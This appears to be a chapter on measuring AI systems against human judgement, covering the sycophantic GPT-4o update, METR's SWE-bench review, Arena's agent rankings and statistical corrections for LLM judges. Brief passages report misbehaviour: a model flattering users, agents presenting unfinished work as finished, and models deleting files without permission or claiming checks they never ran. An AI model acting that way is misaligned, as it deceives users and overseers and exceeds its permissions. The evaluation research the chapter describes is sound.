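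Before launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and separate safety tests, but its launch process had no test for flattery. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they used the product. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tested it said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

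OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users in the A/B test probably would not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had both trained and tested the update partly on thumbs-up ratings. If flattery earns approval, a model trained this way will flatter more, and the flattery will then improve its test results. Ratings given right after an answer can also hardly capture this kind of harm, since someone who makes an impulsive decision on a chatbot's encouragement may be pleased with the chatbot at the time.

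OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an additional trial phase for volunteers. But one episode is not enough to show that testers' impressions should generally overrule an A/B test. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have vague doubts about half of all updates, those doubts are not a useful reason to stop one.

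The company also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. Once people have identified a failure, a team can often write an automatic test for it. Expert testers are therefore most valuable for finding problems that nobody has identified yet, so the bank should give them time to explore instead of a fixed list of questions.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 had better benchmark scores, but many users wanted GPT-4o back, often because they found it warmer. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

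Complaints of this kind do not show how many users agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April episode, reports 500 million weekly users and acknowledges that a single default cannot suit them all. If 1% were strongly attached to GPT-4o, that would be 5 million people, enough to fill the forums, but an average over all users in an A/B test would hardly move. A company that plans to remove something should therefore look at how strongly its most frequent users react as well as at the average.

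### Usage is a preference mixed with price

People choose a model for its price, speed and availability as well as for its answers, so usage doesn't measure answer quality alone. It may still seem more reliable than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because people who keep using a model spend time or money on it. Arena (2026) listed a median cost of $11.57 per agent task for Claude Fable 5.2 in early December, compared with $1.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that uses Sol may well think Fable is better, but not worth more than ten times the cost.

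The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and publishes how much text each model processes. *State of AI* (2026), a study of these data, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. The study interprets this as a sign that customers are not very sensitive to price.

That conclusion does not follow from the comparison, because cheap models are often worse. Suppose halving a model's price would by itself raise its usage by 50%, but models at half the price are typically weak enough to lose a third of their users. The two effects cancel (1.5 × 0.67 = 1), so the chart shows no relationship between price and usage even though customers care a lot about price. Comparing the same model's usage before and after a price cut would give a better estimate. The study does find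 large differences between parts of the market. Some cheap models attract very high volume, some expensive ones keep strong demand for important work, and Qwen2 7B had little usage at about 5 cents per million tokens.

Usage on OpenRouter also mostly reflects developers' decisions. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that a few models and a few apps dominate the platform. OpenRouter's own chat window, where people choose a model and type to it directly, processed about 13 billion tokens in a week in April 2025. That was less than 1% of the platform's total, which had by then reached more than 250 billion tokens a day. Most of the rest came through other companies' software, whose users may not know which model they are talking to. Some apps do not allow OpenRouter to publish their figures, and some developers name a backup model for when their first choice is unavailable.

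Measuring usage in tokens adds another distortion. If one model writes 1,500 tokens per answer and another writes 500, the first will show three times the usage for the same number of questions. One programming agent running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of short chats.

Usage is easier to interpret within one service. The bank's customers pay nothing for either version of the assistant, so price cannot explain a difference in usage between two random groups. It may still be unclear whether a difference is good or bad. Fewer return visits could mean that customers have given up on the assistant or that it solved their problem the first time, and the bank would have to check the accounts to find out which.

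### Experts as judges of real work

For professional work, clicks and usage don't show whether the result is good enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They built tasks from the actual work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The occupations came from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experts from the same occupation then compared a model's finished product with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

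The work of the best models of 2025 was approaching the professionals' in quality. Performance had been improving roughly linearly, so today's models very likely do better. More reasoning, more background information and better supporting software also improved the results. The researchers released 220 of the tasks and an automatic grader, which is much cheaper than the experts but only predicts their verdicts.

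For an expert, comparing two products is different from deciding whether to use one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined that decision for software. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects and counts a model's code change, or *patch*, as correct if it passes a set of tests. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to accept it.

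METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches written by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even experts who knew a project well disagreed with its earlier decisions about a third of the time. On average, though, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable.

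METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the share of problems on which the models passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

The models made 475 attempts, five for each of 95 problems, and 265 of them (56%) passed the tests. The unadjusted gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate was 35 points, so about 21% of all attempts must have been accepted, or 37% of those that passed. The latter rate is a little over half the 68% for human patches.

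The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so the gap is clearly real but its size is uncertain. METR also found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had been the best of their time.

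Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests can miss even large differences in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems.

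The models in the study had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after a review, so the results do not show that models are unable to write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. But a test suite still cannot check whether code follows conventions that nobody has written into it.

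A bank can use the same design for its assistant's replies. Its specialists would review a mix of replies from the assistant and experienced employees, without knowing which are which. If they approve 60% of the assistant's replies, the bank needs the approval rate for the employees' replies to judge whether that is bad.

### Measuring agents in real sessions

Arena has also moved toward measuring real work. Voting between two answers is impractical when an agent may work for half an hour and produce dozens of files, so in June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking based on what happens while people use a single agent for their own tasks (Arena, 2026). In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

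The first version used five signals:

| Signal | What Arena counts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether messages with explicit praise outnumber explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Recovery from errors | How many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails |
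| Invented tools | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist |

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, which makes the ranking a large experiment. For each signal, a model's score is

effect = average result with this model − average result over all models, each weighted equally.

If users confirm success in 66% of one model's tasks and the average over all models is 60%, the model's effect is +6 percentage points. Without random assignment, people might give the hardest tasks to the best model, which would make it look worse. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight because models and tasks change.

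The June ranking averaged the five signals, two of which needed no human judgement. Arena updated its method in November, and its ranking no longer shows the signal for invented tools, which leaves four. As with any composite index, the order depends on which signals are included and how they are weighted. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers more than a million coding sessions. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points overall, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher on completing tasks, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so a buyer who only wanted the task done would have had little reason to pay four times as much for Fable.

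Results in real sessions also differ from those on benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup adapted to it, but it was only 13th in Arena's early December update of its overall agent ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 came first. These results don't contradict each other, because the two evaluations use very different tasks and supporting software.

"Confirmed success" is still closer to user satisfaction than to task success, because the user decides whether the task succeeded. A user who believes the agent has run all the checks will click "approve" even if it has run none. Arena observed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as finished, which it calls "bluffing".

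The *Alignment Index*, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to 8 October, measures three kinds of misconduct in real sessions: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. Arena compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

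Users often cannot see such things, but the session record can reveal them. If an agent reports that all tests passed and the record contains no command that ran them, the report is false, even if the user was satisfied. The bank can check the record in the same way whenever its assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled a card.

Few of Arena's users are disputing a card payment, but the bank can copy Arena's method by assigning two models at random to its own customers and recording what happens. When a customer writes "no, the other card", the bank can check the record to see whether the assistant then acted on the right card.

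## Correcting automatic scores with a small sample of human ratings

An LLM judge could grade all of the bank's conversations overnight, while the bank's specialists might have time for only 200 a month. The automatic scores may be consistently too high or too low, because LLM judges and people apply somewhat different criteria, as in DSArena. The specialists' ratings are closer to what the bank wants to know, but 200 of them leave a wide margin of error. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the human ratings to estimate the average error of the automatic scores, and then corrects for it.

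An error of the same size for every model would not change their ranking, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how a judge's errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 84 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 84 right and two more, so it differs from the judge twice and scores 98%. Model B gets the same 84 right and six more, so it scores 94%. Model B is better but scores lower because it loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

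### The corrected score

Suppose an automatic check passes 82% of 10,000 conversations. The bank draws another 200 at random from the same month, runs the check on them and has people rate them too:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Check fails | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

On these 200 conversations, the check passes 80% and people pass 71%, so the check is 9 points too generous. The prediction-powered estimate is

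mean automatic score on the large sample + mean of (human − automatic) on the rated sample
= 82% + (71% − 80%) = 73%.

The 73% is higher than the human raters' 71% because the check passed a slightly smaller share of the 200 conversations than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were a little worse than usual.

The estimate is right on average even if the check is poor, because the check's average error is the same in both samples and cancels out. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes this point and traces the method's links to older techniques from survey sampling. A poor check does make the estimate less precise. With a for the automatic score, h for the human score, N for the size of the large sample and n for the number of rated conversations, the standard error is

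SE = √[Var(a) / N + Var(h − a) / n].

For pass-or-fail scores, Var(h − a) is d − δ², where d is the share of conversations on which the two disagree and δ is the gap between their pass rates. The check and the people disagree on 30 of the 200 conversations, or 15%, so

SE = √[0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.09²) / 200] = 2.7 points,

and the 95% margin is 5.3 points. The human ratings alone would give 6.3. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 rated conversations, so running the check on a million more would only reduce the margin to 5.2.

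If the two disagreed on 25% of the conversations instead, with the same pass rates, the margin would be 6.9 points, and the bank would do better to ignore the check.

### Giving the check the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the automatic scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (automatic mean on the large sample − automatic mean on the rated sample).

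With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it is the human mean. The best weight is

λ = Cov(h, a) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(a)].

For the bank, the covariance is 0.68 − 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.112, so λ is 0.112 / (1.02 × 0.16), or 0.69. The estimate becomes 71% + 0.69 × 2 points = 72.4%, with a margin of 5.0 points. In large samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as the estimate from human ratings alone.

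The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the automatic and human scores. The best weight multiplies the variance of the human mean by 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N). When there are many more automatic scores than ratings, n/N is close to zero, and each rating is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ratings.

| Correlation ρ | Value of each rating | 200 ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 |
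| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 |

The bank's automatic check agrees with people on 85% of conversations, but its correlation with their ratings is only 0.62. Combined with the check, the bank's 200 human ratings are therefore about as informative as 320 human ratings alone. The agreement rate is a poor guide to the check's usefulness because a check that passed every conversation would agree with people 71% of the time while providing no information.

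*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar gain in product search at Amazon. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about the same as labelling 48 searches by hand. The verdicts cost $946, which is a lot for the equivalent of 18 more labelled searches, but verdicts on 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per search.

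Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system from 100 labels, which took experts two hours. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The uncorrected scores were all too high and did not distinguish the versions. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would have picked the best of three versions a third of the time.

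### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half of the ratings

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge's verdicts, however many there are, can then at most halve the number of human ratings needed for a given precision. The proof applies to every unbiased method that uses pass-or-fail scores and a random sample of ratings.

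Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an automatic judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ratings, is 0.44, and each human rating is worth 1.8 ratings used without the judge. If the judge instead accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, each rating is worth only 1.25. When a model is rarely wrong, even a few errors by the judge are many relative to the model's own.

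The limit therefore matters most for the strongest new models, since there may be no better model to judge them. It is higher when judging is easier than doing the task, or when a developer has trained the judge specifically for judging. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, the limit is 2/ε. The bank's check is wrong on 15% of conversations and the assistant fails on 29%, so the limit is 2 / (0.15 / 0.29), or 3.9. The actual value of 1.6 is much lower because the limit assumes the most helpful pattern of errors.

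Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gains on MMLU and MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of a rating exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gains somewhat. The models tested are now very old, but the proof does not depend on them.

### Choosing which conversations people rate

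The bank can get more from 200 ratings by concentrating them where the check is least reliable. Suppose 75% of conversations are routine questions, on which the check disagrees with people 5% of the time, and 25% are disputes, on which it disagrees 45% of the time. The check is 1 point too generous on routine questions and 33 points too generous on disputes. Weighted by their shares, the errors give the same correction as before:

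0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−33) = −9 points.

A purely random sample of 200 would contain about 150 routine questions and 50 disputes. If the bank rates 100 of each instead, the margin of the unweighted estimate falls from 5.3 points to 4.4. This method, called *stratified sampling*, works only if the bank weights the two groups by their true shares. If it simply averaged the 200 differences, it would get a correction of −17 points and an estimate of 65%.

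Researchers can also group conversations by the judge's confidence, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, and assign more ratings to the groups where the right verdict is less certain. Stratification still requires human ratings, though. Dorner and colleagues found that, for the strongest models, adding a judge to a stratified sample rarely more than doubled the value of the ratings.

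A sample that is neither random nor correctly weighted can make the correction badly wrong. Suppose the bank asks people to rate 200 conversations that ended in a complaint. People pass 80 of them and the check passes 127, a gap of 23.5 points. Subtracting this gap from 82% gives 58.5%, which is too low because the check is far less misleading on ordinary conversations. Rating more complaints would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Divekar warns that old ratings can cause the same problem, because customers' questions change over time.

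### Modelling the judge's mistakes

An alternative is to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. It uses the check's *sensitivity*, the share of good conversations that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad ones that it fails:

corrected rate = (automatic pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

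In the bank's random sample, the sensitivity is 136/142, or 96%, and the specificity is 34/58, or 59%. The corrected rate is (0.82 + 0.59 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.59 − 1), or 74.7% before rounding the inputs. The estimates compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 71.0% | 6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 73.0% | 5.3 points |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 72.4% | 5.0 points |
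| Sensitivity and specificity | 74.7% | 7.6 points |

Here the method based on error rates is less precise than ignoring the check, but it can still work when the sample has an unusual share of bad conversations. Suppose that in the complaints the check passes 77 of the 80 good conversations and fails 70 of the 120 bad ones. These rates are close to those in the random sample, and the formula gives 74% instead of 58.5%. But this requires the check to be equally good at spotting failures in complaints and in other conversations, which may not be true.

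The size of the bias also depends on the assistant. With the same error rates, the check would pass about 69% of conversations if the true rate were 50%, 80% if it were 71%, and 93% if it were 95%. It would overstate the weakest assistant's rate by 19 points and understate the strongest's by 2, so a correction estimated for one assistant should not be applied to another.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that error rates do not always carry over either. Suppose a new version of the assistant also succeeds 71% of the time, but writes so fluently that the check passes 60% of its bad conversations instead of 41%. The automatic pass rate rises from 80.0% to 85.4%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 81%, which turns a false gain of 5 points into one of 10. In general, the correction divides such an error by

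J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0.54 for the bank's check. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

This can happen with real models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for two models could make the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable because it used separate human ratings for each model. The bank should likewise collect new ratings for each version it wants to compare.

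Shen and colleagues estimate the error rates and the failure rate together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human ratings. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. The stratified version of the method had up to about 30% less mean squared error than the best alternative, mainly when there were few ratings. Mean squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many ratings.

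*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the automatic judge's error rates to test whether a model fails less often than some limit. Suppose the bank will launch the assistant only if it is confident that fewer than 30% of conversations fail. If the true failure rate were 30%, the judge would mark about 20.5% of conversations as failures. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates lowers the threshold to 16.7%. The judge marks 18% as failures, so the bank cannot yet be confident enough to launch. This test is less likely than prediction-powered methods to approve a model whose failure rate is below the limit, but it shows which kind of mistake makes the judge unreliable.

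### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can also contribute their judgement before scoring, by writing a *rubric* that lists what a good answer should and should not contain. An LLM judge then checks each point. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

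A rubric for the bank's lost-card case might award 8 points for cancelling the card, 4 for stating when the new one will arrive and 2 for avoiding jargon, and deduct 6 for inventing a fee. A reply that cancels the card in plain language but invents a fee and gives no date earns 8 + 2 − 6 = 4 of a possible 14 points, or 29%. The experts have already set the penalty for an invented fee, so the judge does not have to decide how serious it is. However, the score will not reflect anything important that the experts left out of the rubric.

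OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data: 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. The measure of agreement was *macro-F1*. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × (cases where both give the verdict) / (cases where one gives it + cases where the other does),

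and macro-F1 is the average over "met" and "not met". For the bank's check, F1 is 2 × 136 / (160 + 142) = 0.90 for passes and 2 × 34 / (40 + 58) = 0.69 for failures, which average 0.80. A check that passed everything would get only 0.42, even though it would agree with people 71% of the time.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about the same as physicians' agreement with one another. Later studies had mixed results. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, the grader scored 0.85 and physicians 0.76. That comparison favours the grader, because it was scored against a standard on which the physicians had already settled their differences, while the physicians' score is the agreement between individuals. On a small set of English cases, graders scored about 0.67 and physicians 0.73.

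An automatic grader that agrees with physicians on individual criteria may still get the overall score wrong. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, Gemma 4 31B agreed with HealthBench's physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. But it scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. The gap varied by type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, and a company that uses a rubric still needs human ratings to correct the scores.

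A language model can also write the rubric, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how different rubrics ranked automatically produced clinical notes. In four early experiments, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics had a typical Kendall's τ of 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for a clinician's and a model's. In three later experiments, the model's rubrics did as well as the clinicians' or better, partly because the notes had become more similar in quality and the clinicians therefore agreed less with one another. Clearer wording may not help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people.

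### When the raters disagree

The corrections so far treat a human rating as the truth, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. For the bank, this suggests showing raters the customer's account and the relevant policy, although missing information explained only a small part of the disagreement.

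Disagreement limits how much any judge can help. If r is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same case, and raters judge independently, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average rater could have a squared correlation of at most r with a single rater. Each rating is then worth at most 1 / (1 − r). In HealthBench, physicians found criteria met 77% of the time, so two unrelated verdicts would differ in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Pairs of physicians actually differed in about 22%, which gives

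r = 1 − 0.22 / 0.354 = 0.38.

A perfect judge would thus make each physician's rating worth about 1.6 ratings.

Some raters are also stricter than others. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, but that implies a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points between their individual pass rates. If the same three physicians rated everything, these differences alone would give their average a standard error of 6.6 / √3 = 3.8 points, however many cases they rated. Using more raters would reduce this error.

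Raters sometimes disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a person who thinks both "yes" and "no" are acceptable must normally choose one. If people tend to choose "yes" then and a judge tends to choose "no", they will appear to disagree even though both find the same answers acceptable. The researchers recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In a test with five commercial models that rated toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

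Guerdan and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on prediction-powered inference too. The arithmetic remains valid if the raters are a random sample of the relevant people, but the result is then the share of replies that a typical rater would pass when forced to choose. That is a reasonable measure of whether customers find a reply polite, but a poor measure of whether it follows the bank's policy. For policy questions, the bank should settle disagreements before using the ratings.

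For a fixed budget, rating more conversations is usually better than rating each one twice. With r = 0.38, rating 200 conversations twice is only as informative as rating about 290 conversations once (400 / 1.38). But the bank can measure disagreement between raters only if some conversations have two ratings, so it could give a second rater a random 50 of the 200.

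## Weighing both kinds of evidence in a decision about a service

Suppose the bank has to choose between two versions of its assistant. Version A handles 92% of conversations correctly and version B handles 86%, according to a pass rate corrected with human ratings. Customers give version A an average of 4.1 out of 5 and version B 4.5. The choice depends on how much accuracy the bank would give up for happier customers.

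### Learning the weights from users

One option is to estimate from users' ratings how much each measure matters to them. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating programs that hold spoken conversations.

Their example compares two telephone services for train times. Agent A repeats what it heard and asks the caller to confirm it. Agent B builds what it heard into its next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. In an earlier study of such services, Danieli and Gerbino found that more calls succeeded with the first approach, but calls took about twice as long. They had no way to tell whether success or call length mattered more.

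To measure task success, the evaluator lists the details a call has to convey (the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time) and compares each with the right answer. Some details would match by luck, so PARADISE uses the *kappa* coefficient, κ, which corrects for chance as the rescaled benchmark scores do.

Walker and colleagues invented all their data to illustrate the method. In 100 calls with each agent, A gets 79.5% of the details right and B gets 59%. Chance alone would give 7.9%, so κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

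Conversations also have costs, such as the number of utterances, or the number of utterances that go into repairing a misunderstanding. The formula subtracts these costs from task success:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

Each c is a cost, and α and the w's are weights. N converts a value to a *z-score*, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, which puts κ and a count of utterances on a common scale. A regression then finds the weights that best predict user satisfaction. For this step, the paper uses 16 invented callers, eight for each agent:

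| Average per caller | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |

The number of utterances drops out of the formula, partly because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. That leaves

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs),

which explains 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Agent A is 0.24 standard deviations above the mean on κ and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B's is +0.44. B therefore comes out ahead even though it gets more details wrong. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend.

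A railway might still have good reason to choose A, since six of A's eight callers ended up with every detail right, compared with four of B's. But A's six successful callers gave it only 2.3 on average, because the calls were tedious, while B's four gave it 5.5. The regression's weights reflect what callers liked, so if the railway mainly wants its passengers to catch the right train, it has to give κ more weight than the regression does.

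Walker and colleagues warn against applying one service's weights to another. They also note that κ does not rise when a service suggests an express train instead of a slow one. Once a company has the weights, it can stop collecting ratings and predict satisfaction from the conversations alone. This saves money, but the company may not notice when its customers' tastes change.

### The same method on a coding assistant

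*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied PARADISE to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line programming assistant. Programmers used it to judge whether a medical records system met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. For each requirement, the assistant had to say whether the software met it, explain why, and point to the relevant code. The programmers rated their agreement with each part of its answer from 1 to 4, and two experts agreed on the reference answers.

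| Part of the answer | Average rating (out of 4) | F1 against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The part with the lowest F1 had the highest rating. In one case, the requirement was about procedures for creating passwords, but the assistant cited the file for resetting them. The participant strongly agreed with this plausible but wrong answer.

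The F1 score for reasoning measures how similar two texts are, so it does not mean that about half of the explanations were right. The F1 score for code location is higher than both the precision (0.151) and the recall (0.142) that the study reports with it, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same answers. An F1 score calculated from that precision and recall would be about 0.15. Whether the reported score or the calculated one is correct, the assistant usually pointed to the wrong code, and participants usually agreed with it.

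The regression is much weaker evidence. It started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and only 32 conversations, and removed the least significant predictor at each step until three remained:

Satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(turns that supply information) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns).

Task success is not in the formula, and Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction. But the 21 predictors they started with explained 73% of the variation among 32 conversations, and 21 columns of random numbers would explain 68% (21/31) on average. Task success was also the last predictor removed, with p = 0.134, and the reported figures imply that removing it cut the explained variation from 42% to about 37%. If the true correlation between success and satisfaction were 0.3, a study of 32 conversations would fail to detect it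 about 60% of the time. The results therefore don't establish whether task success mattered.

The success measure is also hard to interpret. It ranges from 0.55 to 1.80, so it cannot be an ordinary κ, which has a maximum of 1. The second predictor in the formula correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so participants may simply have disliked long conversations.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising an assistant to score well on their formula, because that would make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate. The warning holds even if the formula's weights are wrong, because a developer can raise any score that leaves out correctness even if the assistant gets no more correct. GPT-4o's withdrawn update showed that users may at first like the result.

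### How the scale decides the winner

The bank could instead choose the weights itself. Suppose it decides that accuracy and ratings are equally important and gives each a weight of one half. It still has to put them on a common scale. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so 4.1 becomes (4.1 − 1) / 4 = 0.775 and 4.5 becomes 0.875. If accuracy runs from 0% to 100%, the composite index is

A: (0.920 + 0.775) / 2 = 0.848
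B: (0.860 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.868,

and B wins. But nobody at the bank would consider an assistant with 30% accuracy, so someone might reasonably propose a scale from 80% to 100%. Then 92% becomes 0.60 and 86% becomes 0.30:

A: (0.600 + 0.775) / 2 = 0.688
B: (0.300 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.588.

Now A wins by a wide margin, although the assistants, the data and the weights are the same. The shorter scale makes each point of accuracy count five times as much, so one rating point is worth 5 points of accuracy instead of 25. The two assistants tie when a rating point is worth 15 points of accuracy, as it is with an accuracy scale from 40% to 100%.

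Discussing this exchange rate is therefore clearer than discussing weights. With 10,000 conversations a month, B would make 1,400 mistakes and A 800. The bank can ask its managers whether they would accept 600 more mistakes a month for a rating that is 0.4 points higher, whereas hardly anyone could say whether "50% accuracy, 50% rating" is right.

The z-scores in PARADISE do not solve the problem. With two versions and equal weights, they always produce a tie when each version leads on one measure, whatever the size of the leads. With a third version, the result can depend on that version's scores, even if the bank would never choose it. If version C has 60% accuracy and a rating of 4.3, the standard deviation of accuracy is large, so A's 6-point lead adds little to its combined score and B wins. If C instead has 88% accuracy and a rating of 2.0, the standard deviation of the ratings is large,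 so B's lead in ratings adds little and A wins.

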